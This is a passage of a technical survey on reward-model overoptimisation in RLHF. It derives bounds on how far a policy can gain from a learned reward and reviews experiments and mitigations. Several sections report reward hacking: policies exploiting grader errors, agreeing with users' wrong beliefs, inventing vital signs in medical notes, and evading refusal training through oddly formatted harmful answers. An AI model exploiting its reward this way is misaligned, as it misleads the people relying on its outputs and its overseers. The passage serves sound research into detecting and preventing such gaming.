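There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true reward R of each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is not the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry formula.) A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, independently of the rest. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs that somebody chose without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards,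 so it earns μ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy must not exceed K. Its gain Δ, the amount by which its average true reward exceeds μ, then satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two ceilings, and the lower one applies.

**The divergence ceiling, σ√(2K).** Let J be the response that the policy picks. Under the starting policy, J carries no information about rewards, so R_J − μ is normal with variance σ². For every t > 0, a standard property of the normal distribution then gives

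E₀[exp(t(R_J − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2),

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. (The inequality is strict only if some prompts admit no response, in which case the model supplies a fallback worth exactly μ.)

The second ingredient is an inequality that holds for any quantity f:

E_π[f] ≤ KL + log E₀[exp(f)].

The inequality follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With a penalty of strength 1 and f as the reward, no policy can score above log Z, where Z = E₀[exp(f)]. Here the inequality applies to the joint distribution of rewards, data, prompt and choice. Only the choice differs between the two policies, so the divergence between the joint distributions is the policies' average divergence, which is at most K.

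Setting f = t(R_J − μ) gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and their sum is σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derived bounds of this kind before the theorem and showed how overestimation by the learned reward reduces the true gain.

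**The data ceiling, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, whose expected reward stays at μ. Any gain must therefore come from admissible responses in the data. Even with access to their exact rewards, a policy could at best choose the one with the highest reward, or get an expected reward of μ if all of their rewards were below μ. So Δ ≤ E[Z], where Z is now the largest value of R − μ among these responses, or zero if none is positive.

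To bound E[Z], replace the largest term by the sum of all the terms:

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + Σ E[exp(t(R − μ))] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The sum has at most 2pM terms on average, because each of the 2M responses is admissible with probability p. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · E[Z]) is at most E[exp(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

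This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The slow growth comes from the normal distribution's thin tail. The best of 100 standard normal draws is 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9. Noise in the labels doesn't affect the ceiling, because the proof already assumes the policy has the exact values of the compared rewards.

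### How close can a policy come?

Aouad and colleagues show that both ceilings have the right form by constructing data and a policy that nearly reach them. They take √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For a given prompt, the starting policy chooses uniformly among the ranked responses that are admissible. The trained policy draws e^K of these at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked. Picking the best of s equally likely responses costs a divergence of at most log s, so the policy stays within its budget. (For budgets below log 2, where e^K rounds down to a single draw, the policy instead takes two responses and favours the better one slightly.)

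This is best-of-N with a perfect ranking. For large budgets and data sets its gain approaches

σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

The square root inside the logarithm roughly halves the data term, so the gain can fall short of the ceiling by a factor of up to √2. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. As the number of responses grows, the average loss from ranking errors approaches zero, so the same limit holds.

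Some of the remaining gap comes from choosing all comparisons in advance. If every response were admissible and each comparison could depend on earlier results, a knockout tournament with noiseless labels would find the best of M + 1 responses in M comparisons and nearly close the gap.

However, the theorem only limits how high the true reward can rise. It does not predict overoptimisation, in which the true reward peaks and then falls. In the construction, the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward given the data. Any policy's average learned reward therefore equals its average true reward, so a larger budget can never lower it, and gains level off at the data ceiling. Real reward models extrapolate, often wrongly, to responses unlike those in the data, which can cause the true reward to fall.

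### The experiment

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale. Their gold model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and they built the learned reward models on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, about a third of which were on coding. Pairing off the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all.

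For each setting they compared ten reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N for many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also used exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, without training a policy.

They fitted four curves to the peaks, each of the form a + b · f(M). The table gives the share of variance explained, R², for some of the settings:

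| Learned reward model, labels and method | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The paper's headline fit of 97% to 99% is for the runs with clean labels. When 33.6% of the labels were randomly reversed, the fit was 95% to 96%, which still seems remarkably good.

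The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much less decisive between √(log M) and log M. For the smallest reward model, statistical tests could not separate the two, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger models with clean labels, the tests favoured √(log M). The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. When scaled to meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points. The choice hardly matters for planning, because even at 30 million comparisons the total rise predicted by log M would be only about 10% larger than that predicted by √(log M).

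Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest data set covered just two prompts and gave the reward model a single update. The curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They also fitted only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred, so the experiment doesn't directly test how the KL budget should grow.

### Setting the KL budget from the data

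The theorem nevertheless suggests a rule. A budget far below log(1 + 2pM) leaves possible gains unused, and a budget far above it buys nothing that the data can support. K should therefore grow like log M. With an invented p of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Comparisons M | Data limit on useful K, log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
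| 30,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.6 |

Each hundredfold increase in data adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence limit. The first increase raises the largest possible gain by 31%, and the second raises it by a further 19%. For best-of-N, whose divergence is about log N − 1, raising the divergence by 4.6 means drawing 100 times as many responses.

The construction requires the stricter limit log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast. A hundredfold increase in data then raises the limit by 2.3 and allows ten times as many draws.

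*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a still smaller number by a different analysis. It bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows like ε√N, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sum is smallest when N grows like ε^(−2/3). If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, as it often does when the model can represent the true reward, N should grow like the cube root of M. A hundredfold increase in data then multiplies N by about 4.6, which adds about 1.5 to the budget. If the reference policy already gives reasonable probability to every response the comparison policy might produce, the best N grows only like log(1/ε), and the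 budget hardly changes.

All of these rules give the rate at which the budget should grow but not its starting value, because nobody knows p for a real data set. A developer could measure the peak once and extrapolate. If gold reward peaked at a divergence of 3 with 10,000 comparisons, the rules would put the budget for a million comparisons between 4.5 and 7.6. That range is wide, but it excludes raising the budget even tenfold for this hundredfold increase in data.

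Finding the peak requires some true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, takes learned and true scores for a sample of responses and calculates the N at which average true reward stops rising. In their simplest example, the learned score u is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The average true reward under best-of-N is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)), which is highest at 12 or 13 draws. The true scores may come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response. But the sample has to include enough responses with high learned scores, because a small random sample contains few of the responses that a large N would select.

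New comparisons can also extend the budget. Gao and colleagues considered dividing a run of total distance d into k rounds and fitting a new reward model to the current policy's responses before each round. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the final gold reward is βd · log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round and gold reward rose, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. The diminishing gains match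 the formula, though the researchers did not test its assumption that α and β stay fixed.

### Where the law may fail

The assumption that rewards are independent is probably the furthest from practice. Under this assumption, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. All of the experiment's test prompts were new, so the reward models should have produced almost no gain. They did help, because a neural network generalises from the responses it was fitted to. In the theorem, p roughly represents this generalisation by letting different prompts share responses. If true reward depended on ten measurable features of a response, enough comparisons would determine the reward of every response, and the data ceiling would no longer apply. So although the √(log M) curve is well supported as an empirical pattern, the experiment does little to confirm the proof's explanation of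 it.

**Normal rewards.** The gold scores were not normal either, but skewed towards low values, on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The upper bounds may still hold, because their proofs use normality only through the inequality for E[exp(t(R − μ))]. They therefore also cover distributions with thinner upper tails.

When rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can gain a lot of average reward at a small KL divergence. Suppose that rewards start at 1 and exceed any larger value x with probability 1/x². A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to its average reward, at a divergence of 0.08. For normal rewards with σ = 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.4. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy tails a policy can reach any average reward at a divergence arbitrarily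 close to zero. If the extreme scores are errors, learned reward can therefore rise without limit while true reward stays where it was, however tightly KL divergence is restricted.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But failing to find an exploit that gains much reward with little divergence is weak evidence that none exists, and reward models with a different design may have heavier tails.

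Human labels are less consistent than a single model's. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared reward models trained on labels from crowdworkers, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with added noise, and from GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. With the first two, the policies' win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the single GPT-4 annotator it did not fall, and researchers relying on that result alone would have wrongly concluded that much longer optimisation was safe. A held-out label differed from the majority vote 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Consistency does not always prevent a decline, though, since Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall with entirely consistent labels.

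Gold-model experiments don't measure the gap between labels and what people want. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "A sponge" has a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 draws, best-of-N selects an answer that defines a pothole as a structural weakness in a road, which has a gold score of 0.55. The experiment's measure treats this as an improvement, but most people would prefer the sponge. A law fitted to gold scores describes how well one reward model can imitate another, and people's preferences may be harder to learn.

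Aouad and colleagues tested only limited optimisation, because both of their methods choose among responses that the reference policy has already written. With 8,192 responses, best-of-N reaches a divergence of about 8 from that policy, and no reweighting of the responses can exceed about 9, so the experiments would miss any peak in true reward beyond that point. Reinforcement learning can go much further and develop exploits that selection misses, such as the formatting exploit that Wang, Du and colleagues found.

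Longer training runs do show a clear fall in gold reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies for 600 steps against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In a run on medical questions, gold reward on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. On science questions, gold reward fell 22 points from its peak. A rubric is not a fitted reward model, so these runs don't test the dependence on M. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

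## When does a small reward-model error guarantee a good policy?

Developers choose a policy by its learned reward but care about its true reward. The quantity to bound is therefore the policy's regret, which is the true reward of the best available policy minus its own. Let r(π) and r̂(π) be a policy's average true and learned reward, π* the policy with the highest r(π), and π̂ the policy with the highest r̂(π). Then

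r(π*) − r(π̂) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π̂)] + [r̂(π̂) − r(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest learned reward. So the regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the trained one. Errors on responses that neither policy gives don't affect this bound.

### Errors that are small on every response

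Suppose |r̂ − r| is at most e on every response. Each of the two remaining brackets is then at most e, so the regret is at most 2e. A policy can reach this bound. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0 and the reward model gives both 0.5, then e is 0.5, and a policy that chooses the response with true reward 0 has a regret of 1, which equals 2e.

The proof doesn't depend on the training method. With a KL penalty, the same penalty is subtracted from both r and r̂, so the loss in the penalised objective is also at most 2e. In best-of-N sampling, the selected response's true reward is at most 2e below that of the best of the N responses.

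The response with the largest error determines e, so the guarantee can be loose. In the South African example, the reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 6. The bound then guarantees only that regret is at most 12, although no policy in that example can have a regret above 2.

### What training can certify

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so no test can check them all. A test measures an average over the distribution that supplied its examples. Suppose developers check the reward model on 66,000 random responses from the reference policy and find no gross errors. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the reward model makes gross errors on fewer than about one in 22,000 of that policy's responses. But a policy can switch entirely to a type of response that rare at a KL divergence of only 10 from the reference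 policy, about what best-of-N reaches with 60,000 draws.

Even the average error is hard to measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that it is defined by the true reward, which comparisons do not reveal directly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a reward lead of 4 wins 98.2% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 8 wins 99.97%. A reward model that mistakes a lead of 8 for a lead of 4 therefore raises its expected loss by only 0.016, while the same-sized error of mistaking an even match for a lead of 4 raises it by about 1.3. The loss is thus a poor measure of errors between responses that are far apart in quality.

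### From the data to the trained policy

Suppose that developers nevertheless know ε, the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Averaging the error over the trained policy's responses is the same as averaging w times the error over the reference policy's:

E_π[r̂ − r] = E_ref[w · (r̂ − r)].

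By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. This gives

|E_π[r̂ − r]| ≤ ε · √E_ref[w²] = ε · √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)),

where the χ² divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = Σ π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x) − 1.

It is zero when the two policies agree, and some papers put a ½ in front of it. Applying the inequality to each bracket bounds the regret by ε times the sum of two such factors, one for the trained policy and one for the best policy.

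In the South African example ε is 0.19, and the mean absolute error is only 0.006:

| β | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Limit on overrating, ε√(1 + χ²) | Actual overrating, E[r̂ − r] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 5.42 | 705 | 5.04 | 5.04 |

The bound is loose at first, but it becomes nearly exact once the policy has moved most of its probability to one overrated response. At that point w is nearly proportional to the error, and Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the two are exactly proportional.

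A much smaller average error can do as much damage. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a setting where good responses have true and learned rewards of 0, while bad responses have a true reward of −1 but a positive learned reward. Suppose the learned reward of bad responses is 1, and one in a million of the reference policy's responses is bad. The mean squared error is then four in a million, so ε is 0.002. At β = 0.1, the exact solution gives a bad response 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, it gives one 99.8% of the time, and the average true reward falls from almost 0 to almost −1. At this lower β, √(1 + χ²) is about 998, so the limit on overrating is 2.0, which is also the actual amount of overrating.

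The prompts in use can differ from those in the comparison data, just as the policy can change. Tang and colleagues show that the factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a factor for the shift in prompts and a factor for the shift in policy, with the policy factor taken at the prompt where it is largest. If legal questions make up 1% of the prompts in the comparison data but 10% of those in use, the prompt factor is 1.35. Testing the policy on more prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error, because the tests still use the learned reward.

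For the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound in which the error enters squared. Let W be the largest factor by which any response's probability exceeds its reference probability, under any of the policies that result from rewards between r̂ and r. The loss in the penalised true objective is then at most

W · Var(r̂ − r) / (2β),

with the variance taken over the reference policy's responses. Halving every error at a fixed W therefore quarters the bound. On the South African prompt at β = 1, the bound is 1.33 and the actual loss 0.37. At β = 0.5 they are 30 and 4.1, because W has grown from 74 to 840.

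### Which data are safe in the worst case?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which training data would rule out a bad outcome. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and measure average error as the mean of |r̂ − r| divided by the range of r. A data distribution D is safe, for an error limit η and a regret limit L, if every reward model with average error of at most η on D leads to a policy with regret below L.

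Their first result sounds reassuring: any D that gives every possible response some probability is safe once η is small enough. For a single prompt, it is enough that

η < p_min · L/√2,

where p_min is the probability of the least likely response. They also show that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. But among 10^470 responses, at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, and no reward model will ever be that accurate.

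If the error bound η is fixed in advance, many data distributions D are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the responses it uses have a total probability below η under D. A reward model can give those responses the maximum score and be right about all others. Its average error is then below η, but the bad policy is optimal under it. The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model may learn from the comparison data to penalise harmful answers in ordinary prose, but the data may contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

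Choosing better data doesn't always help. If at least 1/η bad policies share no responses, every D must give at least one of them little probability, so every D is unsafe. When η is 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough to cause this.

Regularisation penalises the trained policy for moving away from the reference policy. With this penalty, if D covers every response and the error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal under the penalised true reward. For a fixed error limit, however, Fluri and colleagues find unsafe distributions at every penalty strength. They also prove that in standard RLHF, with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty, the data distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

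The exact solution shows why the penalty fails here. If other responses score about 0, a response with reference probability p makes up more than half of the policy's output once its learned reward exceeds about β · log(1/p). For β = 0.1 and p = one in a billion, this threshold is about 2.1. If the response's true reward is 0, a score that high adds only about two billionths to the average error. As p shrinks, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the response's contribution to the average error falls almost in proportion to p.

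This argument puts no limit on the learned reward. If all learned rewards lie within a range B, the exact solution can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(B/β), so the mean absolute error can't grow by more than that factor. For B = 1, the factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, which is a useful guarantee, but it is 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^434 at the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

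Fluri and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case. A single adversarial reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model, and deep learning often does better than the worst case. They leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause, and call their results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems a fair assessment of the theorems alone. But Wang, Du and colleagues trained two reward models that had the same held-out accuracy and led policies to nearly opposite failures, which shows that ordinary training can also produce errors that are not visible in an average.

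For training without a penalty, the paper also gives a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Writing them down requires knowing the true reward, so developers can't use them to test D on a real task.

### Best-of-N under a fixed average error

Best-of-N can select a response only if it is among the N draws, so the probability of selecting it is at most N times its reference probability. The ratio w is therefore at most N, and so is 1 + χ², which equals the average of w over the trained policy's responses. The inequality then limits overrating to ε√N.

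Huang and colleagues prove that regret can grow at this rate. For any ε up to ¼ and any sufficiently large N, they construct a case in which best-of-N has a regret of at least order ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors, even though a good policy lies close to the reference policy. In a simpler example, ordinary responses have a true and learned reward of x, while one response in N is worthless, with a true reward of 0 but a learned reward just above x. The root-mean-square error is about x/√N, so if that error is fixed at ε, x can be as large as ε√N. The N draws include a worthless response about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then selects it, so the average loss is about 0.63 · ε√N. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.06 at 100 draws and 0.63 at 10,000.

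The theorem needs a different example for each N. In any one example, regret stops growing once the exploit appears almost every time. So the theorem shows that the guarantee weakens as N grows, but a particular reward model may never show this effect.

The learned reward doesn't show whether regret is rising. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that best-of-N beats a random reference response on learned reward N/(N + 1) of the time, regardless of its regret.

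A cleverer method of selection can't escape the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues also consider every method that may draw responses and see their probabilities and learned rewards. For each, there is a case in which its regret is at least

¼ · ε√(1 + χ²),

where χ² measures how far the comparison policy is from the reference policy and 1 + χ² is at least 16. The Cauchy–Schwarz factor is thus a real limit on what a reward model of known average error can guarantee. Best-of-N falls short even of this. Whatever N a developer chooses, there are cases with good coverage in which its regret is of order ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where a method based on χ² would achieve order ε. For ε = 0.001, those are 0.01 and 0.001.

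In their experiments, the effect of heavy sampling depended strongly on the reward model. With 8,192 samples from the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6%. Reward models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. On a harder set of math problems, even the smallest reward model did not measurably lower accuracy. Heavy sampling against an imperfect reward model is therefore often worthwhile, but we can't tell when from a bound on the reward model's average error alone.

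### Heavy-tailed errors

Most developers limit KL divergence rather than χ², and a small KL divergence does not imply a small χ². Kwa and colleagues show how much can go wrong when KL divergence is small but χ² is large. They call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if the chance p(t) of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a.

Their proof changes the reference policy in one simple way. Take rewards with mean zero and a high threshold t, and raise the chance of exceeding the threshold from p(t) to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on either side as they were. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now earns more than t. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

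(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain stays at least c. With a normal distribution, log(1/p(t)) grows like t², so the divergence grows.

In the earlier example, where rewards exceed x with probability 1/x², a policy gained about 20 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy can get the same gain at a KL divergence of only 0.00015 by producing rewards above 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000. The χ² divergence is about 100 in both cases.

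If the high scores come from errors and the true reward has a light tail, the gain in score brings little improvement in true reward over the reference policy, by the same argument that gives the divergence ceiling.

Such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one of many families of policies with high learned reward, and expect the outcome to depend on training dynamics. Rewards over a finite set of responses can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach, which is what matters in practice. Rewards from the two models they tested mostly didn't look heavy-tailed over that range.

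Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−(t/k)^θ), for a constant k. These are heavy when θ is below 1. The average learned reward of best-of-N grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). For θ = ½, increasing N from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this bound by 4, compared with 1.4 for a normal distribution. They also prove that learned reward stays finite under a limit on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²), but this doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

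### When the problem disappears

When a reward model's errors are light-tailed, limiting a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy also limits how much the reward model overrates the policy's outputs on average. For example, if the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, the average overrating is at most s√(2 · KL).

If the errors are also independent of the true reward, overoptimisation disappears. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that this reward has no upper bound. They assume the conclusion in the last step of their proof, but the exact solution gives a direct proof when the average of exp(r̂/β) is finite. The weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp((r̂ − r)/β). These factors are independent, so the second does not affect the distribution of true reward.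 The policy therefore earns the same true reward as if it had been trained on r itself with the same β. The errors only increase the KL divergence, which doubles if r and the error are normal with equal variances.

Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward is standard normal, and the learned reward is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has large normal errors. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. As one selects for ever higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses those near 1 need the least luck.)

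Real reward-model errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which light-tailed independent errors can't cause, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation. Reward models score responses higher for some features, such as length or confident detail, and too much of such a feature can itself make a response worse.

### What more data can repair

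More comparisons from the same distribution reduce estimation error on the responses it covers. If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, then with a hundred times as many comparisons, 1 + χ² can be a hundred times larger without raising the limit on overrating. This bound complements the law in M and K, which limits how much true reward a policy can gain.

More labels can't reduce ε below the error that misspecification causes. If that root-mean-square error is 0.1, the limit on overrating at χ² = 99 is at least 1, however many labels the raters provide.

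ε provides almost no information about the reward model's error on uncovered responses. A language model gives every sequence some probability, so χ² is finite, but it can be extremely large. The highest-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of only about 13 but a χ² divergence of about 10^578.

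Preference data from a distribution other than the reference policy's can help correct errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Tang and colleagues note that preference data improve their bound by lowering the error on the data's own distribution and by bringing that distribution closer to the trained policy's. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how much the second effect can matter. Suppose a reward model overrates 1,000 bad responses, which together make up one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses, and a correct label fixes only the rating of the response it belongs to. After 1.8 million labels on the reference policy's responses, at least a dozen of the bad responses will still be overrated, with 95% confidence. With a better sampling distribution, about 20,000 labels are enough to fix all 1,000 ratings with the same confidence. No distribution can do this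 reliably with fewer than about 1,900 labels.

Their envelope distribution weights each response by its highest probability under any policy trained on a reward close to the current learned one. The method assumes that the true reward is also close to the learned one, which the researchers admit usually can't be verified. They tested it on 58 trivia questions where the user believes a wrong answer and the grader rewards agreeing with the user. The starting policy gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected grader raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the grader with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers left the error rate above 33%, whereas using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope brought it down to 2.1%.

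In a second test, a model wrote notes on medical consultations, and a grader scored them for completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician, and a language model rewrote the grader's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when those eight notes came from the starting policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

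Eight labels could do this because one kind of error dominated and a rewritten instruction applies to every note. With many unrelated errors, the count of 1,900 to 20,000 labels is probably a better guide. New labels also cover only the responses that somebody thought to sample. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against their repaired reward model, the policy picked up mostly new habits.

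## What can be done without a trusted grader?

Many tasks have no proof checker or test suite, and careful human judgement costs too much to use in training. Developers have only the learned reward, the comparisons it was trained on and perhaps more labels of the same kind. They can still limit how far training moves the policy, lower the scores they trust least, reshape the reward, or refit the reward model as the policy changes.

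### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a reward model is most reliable near the responses it was trained on. On the South African prompt, the penalty can raise true reward from 0.50 to at most about 0.63.

KL divergence is a crude guide to where the reward model's scores are reliable, because a single limit on it allows some responses that the model scores unreliably and rules out others that it scores reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that directly models which responses the reward model's training data supports. With the KL penalty, gold reward started to fall at shorter distances from the starting policy, while the other method let the policy move further without a fall in gold reward.

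The penalty also slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalising the squared length of the policy gradient instead. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the learned reward changes sharply between two similar responses, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that settles on a sharp peak of the learned reward has therefore probably found an error, and the gradient penalty steers training towards flatter regions. This requires computing a second gradient at each step, at slightly shifted parameters.

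In one of their experiments, a small Qwen model solved school math problems and a larger one graded the answers. The gradient grew sharply just as true accuracy collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The researchers also found that resetting the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, leads to flatter regions. Their proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and it doesn't cover errors that extend over a broad, flat region. A steady preference for longer answers is probably such an error.

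PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version. Gao and colleagues saw less overoptimisation with this indirect limit than with an explicit KL penalty, and could not explain why.

Stopping early has much the same effect as a KL penalty, but a developer who sees only the learned reward can't tell when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a rule for developers who can bound the angle between the learned and true reward functions, a measure of how much they disagree. Training stops as soon as another step could lower the reward under some function within that angle of the learned one. In simulated environments the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

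A precaution against reward exploitation at one stage of training can make it worse at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to their reference policy during offline training, which uses a fixed data set, exploited the reward more when they later trained on their own responses.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining their scores:

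- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement

Suppose four of five models mistakenly score response C at 5 and the fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 3.8, the lowest score is −1, and the third rule with c = 0.5 gives 0.92. At β = 0.5, the policy then produces C 32% of the time with the mean, almost never with the lowest score, and 0.15% of the time with the third rule. If all five models score C at 5, every rule gives 5 and the policy produces C 84% of the time, as it does with a single model.

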